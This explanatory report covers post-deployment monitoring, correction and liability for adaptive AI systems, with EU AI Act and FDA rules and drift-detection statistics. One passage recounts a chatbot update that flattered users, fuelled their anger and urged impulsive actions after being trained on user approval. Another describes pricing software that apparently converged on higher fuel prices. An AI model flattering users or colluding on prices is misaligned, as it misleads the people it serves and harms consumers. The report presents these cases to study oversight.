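# Duties to monitor and correct harms that emerge after adaptive AI systems are deployed

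## Adaptive systems, the harms that appear after release, and the duties that follow

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep changing after release. Their makers retrain them on new data, the software adjusts itself as people use it, or it stores facts about each user and responds differently the next time. Tests before release can examine only the version that exists at the time. Harm may appear months later, and sometimes nobody can find a fault in the software. People who build or use such systems may therefore have duties after release to monitor and correct them, report serious harm, and compensate anyone they injure. The difficult question is whether a duty to correct harmful results can work when nobody can identify the specific fault that caused them.

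In this report, a *provider* develops or commissions an AI system and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, that uses the system in its own work.

### How a system changes after release

A *locked* system gives the same output for the same input until someone releases a new version. An *adaptive* system changes its behaviour after release, whether by being retrained, learning from use or drawing on stored information about its users. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, used much the same distinction in its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, and placed products on a spectrum from locked to continuously learning.

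The distinction between adaptive and non-adaptive systems matters less in Europe. The EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, mentions adaptiveness in its definition of an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explains adaptiveness as self-learning that may yield different results from the same inputs, but treats it as optional. A system that never learns after release still counts as AI, so the definition alone creates no legal distinction between the two kinds.

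Scheduled retraining is the most orderly form of adaptation. The provider gathers recent cases, trains a new version and replaces the old one. The FDA divides this into learning, which produces the changes to the algorithm, and updating, which puts the new version into use. A patient with identical readings before and after an update may receive two different scores. In the interval between learning and updating, someone can test the new version before it is used on any patient. A *predetermined change control plan* uses this interval by specifying, with approval in advance, which changes a manufacturer may make to a device and how the manufacturer will test each one.

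Systems that learn from each interaction can change almost continuously. The FDA's paper describes an update cycle that may be fully automatic and may tune the software to one hospital's patients or one physician's preferences. Two hospitals that bought the same product could then have software that behaves differently, so a test at one would be weak evidence about the other.

An AI system can remember a user without any change to its underlying model. The software stores notes on past conversations and supplies them as extra input, so the same question from the same person may get a different answer a month later. An engineer could fairly call the underlying model locked, since the FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* ties that term to fixed parameters and configuration. This report still counts stored memory as adaptation because the system's behaviour changes for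 the user.

A locked model can also go wrong because its surroundings change. *Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs, in the outcomes it predicts, or in the relation between them. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* lists the usual causes in hospitals as new clinical practices, new testing equipment, and changes in patients and diseases. The definition of the outcome can also change. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and in 2016 international guidelines replaced a definition based on signs of inflammation with one based on failing organs. According to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one.

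Most medical AI systems have been locked. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the US market could not adapt, and *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* found few examples of hospital models that were updated even periodically. Developers of chatbots and pricing software have adopted adaptive systems faster, and these products provide some of the clearest cases of harm.

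### Harm that tests before release did not show

*Emergent harm* is harm that arises from a system's adaptation, or from its interaction with users and surroundings, and that did not appear in tests before release. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that these tests check for failures people anticipate, under controlled conditions, and that other failures occur in real use.

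User feedback is one source of harms that appear after release. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, partly by rewarding answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes this to several changes that each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal limiting flattery. Stored memory made the problem worse in some cases. The model did well in standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, and within days began a *rollback*, a return to an earlier version. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so better tests might have caught the flattery. However, the user trial measured approval,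 and rewarding approval was part of the problem.

A similar loop can form in a hospital even when nobody is asked for a rating. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure whose chance of survival a model puts at 9%. Doctors exclude patients below 10% from a treatment that oxygenates the blood outside the body, so this patient goes without it and dies. The death then enters the training data as confirmation of the forecast.

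A change in the patient population caused problems for a sepsis warning model in the spring of 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after its nurses complained. Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy. Many may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled planned surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, but the increase burdened staff whether or not they were.

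Harmful behaviour that arises from interaction between systems is even harder to test for, because it may not exist in any one of them alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines emergent behaviour between AI agents in this way. In one well-documented case, many German petrol stations began in 2017 to adopt software that set prices from past prices, information about competitors and even the weather (*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025). Where two rivals shared a local market and both adopted the software, margins rose by 28%. Where a station had no local rival, prices did not change, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025). This contrast makes it hard to blame any one station's software, and suggests that the programs had adapted to each other and settled on higher prices, at drivers' expense. Scholars still dispute how large the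 danger is in other markets.

### A hospital warning system after six months

The later steps use an invented example, a warning system that scores 20,000 patients a month in 40 hospitals and alerts staff to those it expects to deteriorate. Each month, 1,000 of the 20,000 do deteriorate. The provider retrains the system monthly. At launch its *sensitivity*, the share of real cases it catches, is 80% for everyone. Six months later, sensitivity has risen to 82% for most patients but fallen to 60% in one group.

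| | Deteriorating patients a month | Caught at launch | Caught six months later | Change in missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the group | 950 | 760 (80%) | 779 (82%) | 19 fewer |
| Inside the group | 50 | 40 (80%) | 30 (60%) | 10 more |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 809 (80.9%) | 9 fewer |

The code and data records contain no errors. If the provider judges each new version by the total number of cases it catches, it will rate this one as better. The hospitals are also unlikely to notice the extra misses. Each hospital averages 25 deteriorating patients a month, with just over one of them in the group, so the extra misses average one per hospital every four months.

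*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reports a real counterpart to this example, based on about 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals from 2013 to 2023. The researchers built models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then compared the original models with versions they updated whenever the predicted risks became less accurate across the whole population. Gaps in model performance between groups changed over the decade, which the researchers call fairness drift. When gaps were changing, updating closed some and widened others. Updates to the pneumonia model, for instance, brought predicted risks closer to observed ones for men more than for women, probably because men accounted for about ten times as many cases. The study shows that an update can help the population as a whole while leaving one group relatively worse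 off. It does not show how often full monthly retraining would do this, because the updates were recalibrations and even the most frequently updated model had only six in ten years.

### Manufacturing, design and warning defects

A patient whom the system missed might sue, and a lawyer would then look for a *specific defect*: an identifiable fault in a system's design, production, data or instructions that explains the harm. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law carry weight with US courts, recognises three categories in its 1998 Restatement of product liability. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter from an open law textbook, reprints the definitions:

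- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, however careful the maker was.
- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided foreseeable risks, and its absence leaves the product not reasonably safe.
- A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings could have done so, and their absence has the same result.

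All of them apply to the product as it was when it was sold or distributed. Injury alone is not enough because, as Open Casebook points out, products that work exactly as they should can still hurt people.

Courts can be strict about proof of a defect. In Texas, according to CALI's extract, a malfunction does not generally prove a defect by itself; the injured person must identify the fault and rule out other causes. Tiburicio Ledesma said his new Ford pickup, which had covered about 4,100 miles, lurched out of control and hit two parked cars. A jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded $215,380. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial court had not asked the jury whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications or planned output.

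The hospital system shows no manufacturing defect on these terms. Every hospital runs the version that the provider meant it to run.

A design claim is more promising. In Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*, John Villasenor imagines software for reading MRI scans that, with experience, gets better at spotting some abnormalities but significantly worse at spotting others. A plaintiff could argue that the designers should have prevented that trade-off. *Operational Agency* (2026) adds that a feasible, less risky design is itself evidence of a defect, and that some US jurisdictions also ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Our patient could say that the provider should have blocked any update that made the system so much worse for one group. Given the findings of Davis and colleagues, a provider would struggle to call the general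 risk unforeseeable.

The claim still has weak points. The system worked equally well for everyone at launch, and it is unclear whether each monthly update counts as a new sale. The provider might have checked results by sex and race and missed a group that shares some other trait, such as a kidney disease. Freezing the system at launch would have protected the group, but the system would have caught 19 fewer cases a month elsewhere, and a court may hesitate to call freezing it the reasonable alternative.

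A warning at release would not have helped much either. The provider could have cautioned that performance might shift between groups, but it could not have said which group would be affected or how far performance would fall, and a nurse can do little with such a general warning. The provider can give a useful warning only after someone has looked for the problem and found it.

An adaptive system can injure people without clearly showing any of the three defects, although a good lawyer may still make a case for one. Commentators disagree about how much this matters. Villasenor, in the Brookings paper, is fairly relaxed because courts have adapted product law to new technology before, and because companies that sell the ability to learn as an advantage should be responsible for what the system learns to do. Sundholm, in *Navigating the Frontiers of MedTech*, is more worried because the opacity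 of some adaptive systems can make it difficult or impossible to identify what went wrong and who is responsible. Villasenor makes a strong argument about who ought to bear the loss, but it is less helpful to a patient who must first prove the defect.

### Four duties, and who may owe them

The duty to monitor comes first, since it applies before anyone knows of any harm. *Post-market monitoring* is the planned collection and analysis of data on a product's performance and harms once it is in use. Medicine has long done this for drugs, under the name *pharmacovigilance*, to detect, assess and prevent harmful effects. Monitoring usually yields a *signal*, which is information that suggests a possible link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to justify investigation but not to prove the link. Recital 155 of the EU AI Act assigns monitoring to all providers of high-risk systems,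 mentions systems that continue to learn, and calls for analysis of interactions with other AI systems where relevant.

Providers cannot monitor for harm alone. In our example, the provider can pool results from 40 hospitals and run statistical tests on them, but the hospitals know which patients deteriorated. Sidhu and colleagues note that no single actor can see every sign of harm. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

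The EU AI Act requires providers to report a *serious incident* to an authority. It defines this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duty applies even if the provider has not found a defect. However, the provider does need to connect a death to the system, which can be difficult because one missed patient in one hospital looks much like the misses that occurred at launch.

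Correction means changing something so that the harm stops or shrinks. The traditional approach is to find the fault and repair it. Harmful results trigger a *duty to correct outcomes*, which the responsible party meets by reducing those results, whether or not anyone finds a specific defect. In the hospital example, the trigger would be the rise in missed cases inside the group. Only the provider can retrain the model, but a hospital can switch it off, and Wong and colleagues describe the ability to assess and disable alerts rapidly as a responsibility of health systems that use AI.

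Correcting a system does not compensate the people it has already injured. Those who might have to pay include the provider, the hospital and the clinicians. Sundholm would hold all of them jointly liable, as participants in a common enterprise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) accepts that liability without fault could work but considers private insurance more efficient. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive includes software and does not require victims to prove fault. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must still prove a defect, which *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) expects to be difficult with adaptive systems, though courts may sometimes presume one.

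One organisation may owe several of these duties, and the division can shift as people alter the product. *Physical AI* (2026), which covers robots and similar machines, assigns documentation of limits and versions to developers, checks on connections between components to integrators, safeguards to operators, and the tracking of safety-relevant updates to maintenance firms. Each party's duties depend on what it supplies or changes. On this view, a hospital that altered the alert threshold on its own would become partly responsible for showing that the new setting was safe. These are engineering responsibilities and do not by themselves decide who is legally liable.

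## Writing the monitoring plan and limiting in advance how the system may change

A provider starts to meet the duty to monitor by recording in a monitoring plan, before release, what it will watch and how it will respond. A separate predetermined change control plan limits later changes to the system. In the hospital example, the provider should write both plans before the first monthly retraining. If it waited six months, it would have an interest in choosing a measure on which the system had improved.

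### What a monitoring plan has to settle

Sensitivity is the natural measure for a warning system, but hospitals can't calculate it until they know which patients deteriorated. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, note that confirmed outcomes are often delayed, costly or unavailable. A plan therefore also needs faster measures, such as the number of alerts a day and the mix of patients coming in. These faster measures cannot show whether the alerts are right. A daily count would have shown the jump in sepsis alerts in spring 2020 at once, but not whether the model had become less accurate.

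The plan also has to define which alerts count as correct. If a doctor responds to an alert and prevents a patient from deteriorating, the record shows an alert and a patient who stayed well, which looks like a false alarm. Retraining on such records could teach the system to stop alerting for similar patients. One remedy is to count an alert as correct whenever the patient then received emergency treatment, although some of those patients would have recovered without it.

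In the hospital example, a plan that tracks only average sensitivity would record an improvement, so the plan also needs to track groups of patients separately. The provider can list groups by age, sex, ethnicity, hospital and major illness, but every extra group brings more false alarms. In a group with 50 deteriorating patients a month and a true sensitivity of 80%, chance alone pushes the measured figure below 70% in about 3% of months. A provider watching 20 groups of that size should expect about six false alarms every ten months even if nothing has changed. A list also misses any group nobody thought of. Dolin and colleagues suggest searching for the subgroup, above a minimum size, whose results have changed most, but they class this as an open problem.

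Checking results by ethnicity requires sensitive personal data. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act and set out when companies may use such data to detect and correct bias. The use must be strictly necessary, other data must be inadequate, and the company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Hospitals and other deployers may rely on the same permission, but it does not oblige them to look for bias. The deletion rule fits adaptive systems poorly, because a provider may correct a bias and delete the data, and a later update may then bring the bias back.

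Most of the outcome data belongs to the hospitals, and no single hospital has enough of it to notice a change in the affected group. The plan should therefore set one definition of deterioration for all 40 hospitals and a deadline for sending their figures. It should also specify what happens when a hospital sends nothing, since the missing cases may be the ones that would show harm.

The frequency of checks should match the pace of change. A system that its provider retrains monthly needs a check before each release and another when the month's outcomes arrive. According to Dolin and colleagues, clinicians often do these checks manually and sporadically, and significant harm may occur before they notice a decline.

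The trigger is the size of fall that requires action. Dolin and colleagues write it as a simple inequality. If *M₀* is performance before deployment, *M₁* is performance now, and *τ* is the largest acceptable drop, the alarm should sound when

*M₀ − M₁ > τ*

and the evidence is strong enough to rule out chance. (The next section deals with the choice of statistical test.) They would set *τ* by asking how large a drop matters clinically. With *τ* at 5 percentage points, the hospital system as a whole raises no alarm, because *M₀ − M₁* is 80 − 80.9 = −0.9. Inside the group the drop is 80 − 60 = 20, four times the limit.

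A strict trigger catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms. If the group's true sensitivity has fallen to 60%, a rule that acts on any monthly figure below 70% will catch the fall in about 90% of months. Lowering the trigger to 60% would nearly eliminate false alarms but miss the fall in more than half of months.

Finally, the plan should name one person at the provider with the authority to block a release and one at each hospital with the authority to switch the alerts off. They also need a rule, agreed in advance, on whether gains for most patients may offset losses for a few, because no statistical test can settle that question. Without one, whoever is under pressure to release the six-month version will cite the total across all patients to justify it.

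### What EU law asks of providers and deployers

Article 72 of the EU AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for the monitoring plan. Under the amended text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 72*, the provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The effort should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The plan forms part of the technical documentation. A manufacturer that already has a monitoring plan under EU product law, as makers of medical devices do, may add the AI items to that plan if the protection is equivalent.

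Article 72 does not specify any measures, groups, frequencies or trigger levels. The original Act required the Commission to supply some of this detail in a binding implementing act containing a template and a list of what each plan must include. The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to adopt that act. The Commission must instead publish guidance by 2 September 2027, including a template that is voluntary under the amendment's recitals. The European Parliament and Council argue that this lets providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. However, a provider who leaves out results by group breaks no explicit rule. An authority would have to argue that "relevant data" must include those results for the particular system and its risks.

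Deployers also have duties under Article 26. A hospital must use and monitor the system according to its instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used correctly, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

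These duties leave two gaps. Article 26 requires the hospital to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, so a provider that wants monthly outcome data should ask for it in both the instructions and the contract. The minimum period for keeping logs is also short for a system that changes gradually. In our example, a hospital that kept logs for only six months would begin deleting its launch records, which are the baseline for any comparison, just as the fall to 60% became clear.

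### When the EU duties begin

Neither article applies yet. The original Act would have applied the high-risk rules to listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission had proposed making the start depend on the availability of standards and other support, but Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A hospital warning system would probably fall under the 2028 date, since EU law generally treats such software as a medical device.

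The starting date is less obvious for Article 72 and for Article 73, which covers the reporting of serious incidents. The amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 26 is in Section 3, so it is postponed. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026, so on a literal reading both have applied since then.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, however, which are defined in Article 6, in Section 1 of Chapter III. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to the Council, explains that while Article 6 does not apply, no system counts as high-risk, so duties elsewhere in the Act may formally apply but bind nobody. The presentation concerned the Commission's proposal, but the final regulation postpones the same three sections, so the reasoning still holds. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas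 Banka, reaches the same practical result in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which gives the two postponed dates as the start of incident reporting. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* emphasises that the deferral does not affect duties outside Chapter III, but its example is the transparency rules, which do not depend on Article 6.

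Articles 72 and 73 will apply to providers from December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2028 for regulated products. Even before then, providers of medical software in Europe have to monitor it, because EU medical device law requires a surveillance plan.

Systems that reach the market before the relevant date may remain outside the Act for longer, because it will apply to them only after a significant change in their design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. When the Act applies to an adaptive system may therefore depend largely on whether retraining changes its "design", which the amendment does not settle. The provider in our example could say that the inputs, purpose and method are the same and that only the learned values have changed. A regulator could reply that a system which now misses 40% of cases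 in one group, up from 20%, has changed in the way that matters most.

### Approving changes before they happen

US law instead addresses the problem by regulating changes to the system. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Later changes therefore generally require a new submission, and a provider that retrains its system monthly could have to make twelve a year. In 2022 Congress gave manufacturers an alternative by authorising predetermined change control plans.

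The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year, recommends three parts. In the hospital example, they might look like this:

- The list of changes would allow monthly retraining on new records from the 40 hospitals. It would leave out new kinds of input, new types of patient (children, for instance) and any new purpose.
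- The protocol would say how the provider develops, tests and introduces each version, including which cases it tests on, the pass mark, and what it does with a version that fails.
- The impact assessment would set out the benefits and risks of the changes. Here it should mention the risk that retraining helps most patients at the expense of a small group, and show which test in the protocol guards against that.

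FDA staff review the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. The Congressional Research Service notes that, for devices that need full premarket approval, this exemption applies only if the change is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

The EU reaches a similar result by requiring a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) after a *substantial modification*. This is a change after release that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation.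 The European Commission adds in its published answers on the Act that providers of high-risk systems should anticipate such developments in their risk management.

The two regimes differ in who checks the plan. In the United States, the FDA reviews it. In the EU, the provider specifies the changes in advance as part of a conformity assessment, which it carries out itself for many of the listed uses. An outside assessor usually checks medical software above the lowest risk class, so the hospital provider would not be assessing its own system.

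The EU exception also refers to performance, so the plan's wording affects which changes the exception covers. If the provider has promised that sensitivity will stay above 75% in every listed group, a version at 60% falls outside the plan, and the provider must consider whether that version needs a new assessment. If the provider has written only that performance may vary, it can argue that almost any result was predetermined. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, and it would be sensible to rule out such open-ended wording there.

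### What a plan can bound when the system keeps learning

Solaiman (2025) points out in *From Bench to Bedside* that medical device rules have typically dealt with locked algorithms, whereas an adaptive one may produce outputs that nobody expected at approval. A plan cannot list those outputs, but it can limit how the system changes by specifying which data it may learn from, which parts may change, how often a new version may reach patients, and how well that version must perform on a fixed set of cases.

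Limits of this kind work best when someone can test a version before it goes live. A system that learns from every patient leaves no time for that test. One solution is to let a copy do the learning while staff use a stable version, and to replace the stable version only after the copy passes testing. This slows updates somewhat, but it gives the provider a series of saved versions to test, compare and restore. Dolin and colleagues warn that continuous updates otherwise make it harder to control versions and trace the cause of a failure. A continuously updated model may also respond to random fluctuations and lose accuracy without anyone noticing, which may widen gaps for under-represented groups.

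Which version an update is compared with matters as much as how large a drop is allowed. Suppose sensitivity in the affected group falls from 80% to 60% over six updates, or about 3.3 points each time. All six would pass a rule that allows each version to be up to 5 points worse than the last. If the rule instead compared each version with the one at launch, the second update would fail, because sensitivity would have dropped to about 73%.

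The provider cannot limit other changes in advance, so the plan has to rely on monitoring after release to detect them. The provider cannot promise that patients, treatments or recording practices will stay the same, or that nurses will respond to the hundredth alert as they did to the first. Testing a product alone will not show how it behaves alongside another company's product. An assistant that stores notes on a million users behaves slightly differently for each of them, and the provider can test only a sample.

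### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers have used the American option. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues in JAMA Health Forum. The researchers identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had an authorised change control plan. They call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect barriers that nobody has yet identified. Most medical AI is locked, which may explain part of the low uptake, because a manufacturer that rarely retrains its product has little reason to seek approval for retraining.

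Of the plans the researchers found, 90% reported a list of changes, 83% a protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. The missing elements may be in the plans but left out of the records. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices and found that 46.7% had no reported study design and 95.5% had no reported patient demographics. Notification is more worrying for hospitals, because among devices with a notification plan, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions and only 30% used direct correspondence. A hospital could miss a new version unless somebody there rereads the instructions.

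The figures on monitoring plans are even weaker. Dolin and colleagues state that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment. They cite *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed public documents for 692 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. But that review counted something narrower than surveillance plans. It found that the documents for 62 devices (9.0%) included a prospective study for post-market surveillance, meaning a study that follows new patients forward in time.

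A prospective study is different from a monitoring plan. A manufacturer may monitor its product for years using routine hospital records without ever running a prospective study, or it may run one for a year and then stop monitoring. The documents may also omit plans that exist. We therefore can't tell from the review whether the true share of AI devices with a working monitoring plan is well above 9%, or below it. The review does support the narrower claim that a hospital reading the public file on a device will seldom learn how anyone intends to monitor it.

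### A sample plan for the hospital system

The plan below combines monitoring with limits on change. Its figures are illustrative, and clinicians would need to agree on the acceptable losses.

| Item | What the provider and hospitals agree |
|---|---|
| Measures | Alerts a day; sensitivity and false alarms each month |
| Groups | Age, sex, ethnicity, hospital and major long-term illnesses, including kidney disease; a search for unlisted groups every three months |
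| Data | Hospitals send alerts and confirmed outcomes within ten days of the end of each month; the provider keeps them for three years |
| Permitted change | Monthly retraining on records from the 40 hospitals, with no new inputs, patient types or purposes |
| Test before release | 400 past cases of deterioration from each listed group, which the provider never uses for training; sensitivity in every group must stay within 5 points of the launch version |
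| Trigger after release | Sensitivity below 70% in any listed group in any month |
| Response | The provider's safety lead stops further updates within one working day, tells the hospitals, and decides within five days whether to restore an earlier version |
| Hospital's own power | The medical director may switch off the alerts at any time |
| Trade-offs | Gains for other patients do not excuse a failed test or a missed trigger |

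Suppose the affected patients all have the same kidney disease, which is on the list. If the system's sensitivity for them falls steadily, the test before release should stop the update at around the second month, before the worst versions reach a ward. With 400 cases, chance can move the measured sensitivity by about 4 points in either direction. The provider will therefore sometimes block a harmless version or pass one slightly beyond the limit, but it is very unlikely to miss a 20-point fall.

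Blocking the update deprives patients outside the group of the gains from retraining, unless the provider finds a way to retrain without harming patients inside it. Under the plan, the provider makes this choice earlier, while it can still look for a better version.

If the patients share a trait that nobody listed, every version could pass. The three-monthly search is then the best chance of finding them, but it will also turn up groups whose results look worse only by luck. Smaller groups are also harder to test. The affected group produces 50 cases a month across all 40 hospitals, so 400 cases require eight months of records. For a disease one-tenth as common, the provider would need almost seven years of records, so it would have to accept a weaker test or look for data elsewhere.

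### Whether plans become paperwork

A monitoring plan could easily become a document that nobody opens. The provider writes the plan and picks the trigger, so it can choose one that the system will never reach. In Europe the template will be voluntary, and Article 72 does not require the provider to publish its results. In the United States, legislators are unsure whether the FDA has the powers it needs to oversee performance and patient safety after deployment. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress told the agency to identify any changes in the law it would need, while some in the industry think its existing powers are enough. Paperwork also takes time that a small company's engineers could spend examining results.

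If a monitoring plan sets numerical limits, an authority can prove that a provider broke its commitments without finding a fault in the software. Suppose the provider of a hospital's AI system has promised to stop updates when sensitivity in any patient group listed in the plan drops below 70%. If the monthly figure for one group is 60% and the provider releases the next version anyway, the authority needs only the plan and the monthly figures to show the breach. It does not have to explain why the model changed, which may be impossible. A plan that promises only "regular review" and "appropriate action" gives the authority no comparable way to prove a breach.

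Even well-chosen measures are of little use if only the provider sees the results. Hospitals could require in the contract that the provider send them the results for every listed group each month, with the triggers shown alongside. They could also ask for an outside clinician to approve the triggers, because a provider that expects trouble when a strict trigger is crossed will be tempted to set a loose one.

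## Detecting drift in data and performance

A monitoring plan sets how large a fall in performance requires action. The provider still needs a test to distinguish a real fall from chance variation, and the right test depends on what has changed and which data are available.

### Three kinds of drift

Let *X* stand for what the system knows about a patient, such as age, heart rate and blood results, and let *Y* be the outcome, with *Y* = 1 if the patient deteriorates. Then P(X) is the mix of patients, P(Y) is the share who deteriorate, and P(Y | X) is the risk for patients with particular readings. Dolin and colleagues define three kinds of drift in these terms:

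- *Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. A hospital admits more patients over 80, but an 80-year-old with given readings runs the same risk as before.
- *Label shift* is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. Influenza raises the share of patients who deteriorate from 5% to 7%, and those patients have the readings that deteriorating patients usually have.
- *Concept drift* is a change in P(Y | X) while P(X) stays the same. A new treatment halves the risk for patients whose readings look exactly as they did last year.

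| What changes | Test that can detect it | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | Two-sample test on patient records | Records only, without outcomes |
| The outcomes | Comparison of the share of cases then and now | Outcomes for a representative sample of patients |
| The relation between them | Two-sample test on inputs and outcomes together, or a chart of errors | Records matched with confirmed outcomes |

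Real changes rarely fit just one definition of drift. A pandemic may change the mix of patients, the share who deteriorate and what a low oxygen reading indicates, all at once. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing for label shift first and, if there is none, testing inputs and outcomes together for concept drift. When both occur, telling them apart requires more outcome data. A test on inputs alone can't show whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

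In the hospital example, the system can get worse even if the patients and their risks are the same in month six as at launch, because the provider has changed the model. Every test on patient data could then find no change while the system misses twice as many cases in one group. An adaptive system therefore also needs tests that compare its versions and tests of its performance.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for language-model systems, offers a simple comparison of versions. If *gₜ(x)* is what version *t* does with case *x*, the measure is

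*D = P(gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x))*,

the share of cases that the two versions treat differently. Suppose the provider ran the launch version and the six-month version on the same 1,000 deteriorating patients. The total would rise by only 9 catches, but at least 29 patients would get a different result: 19 gained an alert and 10 lost one. As *RADE* points out, a value above zero is not in itself a failure. It tells the provider which cases to inspect.

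### A two-sample test on inputs

Suppose the provider wants to know whether its patients' ages have changed. It takes the 20,000 ages from the launch month and the 20,000 from this month. For each age *x* it works out the share of patients aged *x* or younger in each sample, *F₀(x)* and *F₁(x)*. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two:

*D = max |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|*

At the 5% level, the provider concludes that the ages have changed if

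*D > 1.36 × √((n₀ + n₁) / (n₀ × n₁))*,

where *n₀* and *n₁* are the sample sizes. With 20,000 patients in each sample, the limit is 0.0136, so a shift of 1.4 percentage points in the share of patients under 70 would be enough. One hospital with 500 patients a month would need a shift of 8.6 points. The pooled test will therefore flag changes that no doctor would care about, and the single hospital may overlook changes that matter.

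This test handles one input at a time. Dolin and colleagues suggest measures such as the *maximum mean discrepancy* for comparing many inputs at once. The provider chooses a formula for how similar two patients are, then compares the average similarity within each month's sample with the average similarity between the two samples. If patients resemble others from their own month more than they resemble patients from the other month, the inputs have changed.

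A permutation test shows whether the difference could be chance:

1. Measure the difference between the two samples.
2. Pool all the patients and deal them at random into two new samples of the original sizes.
3. Measure the difference again, and repeat this about 1,000 times.
4. Count the share of random deals with a difference at least as large as the real one. If it is under 5%, treat the change as real.

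The method works for almost any kind of data, but it becomes less able to detect drift as the number of inputs grows, because a shift in one blood test is easily missed among hundreds of stable readings.

### A cumulative-sum chart on errors

Performance calls for a different approach, since the worry is often a slow decline that never looks alarming in any one month. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small excesses. If *xₜ* is the number of missed cases in month *t* and *μ₀* is the number expected, the running total is

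*Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k)*

The chart starts at zero and raises an alarm when *Sₜ* exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* accounts for ordinary chance variation. The total can't fall below zero, so good months don't offset later bad ones.

The provider expects 10 misses a month among 50 deteriorating patients in the affected group. Let *k* be 3 and *h* be 5. If sensitivity falls at a constant rate from 80% to 60% over six months, the monthly misses will be about 12, 13, 15, 17, 18 and 20. The chart's values for the first four months will be 0, 0, 2 and 6, so the alarm comes in the fourth month, when the value first exceeds *h*.

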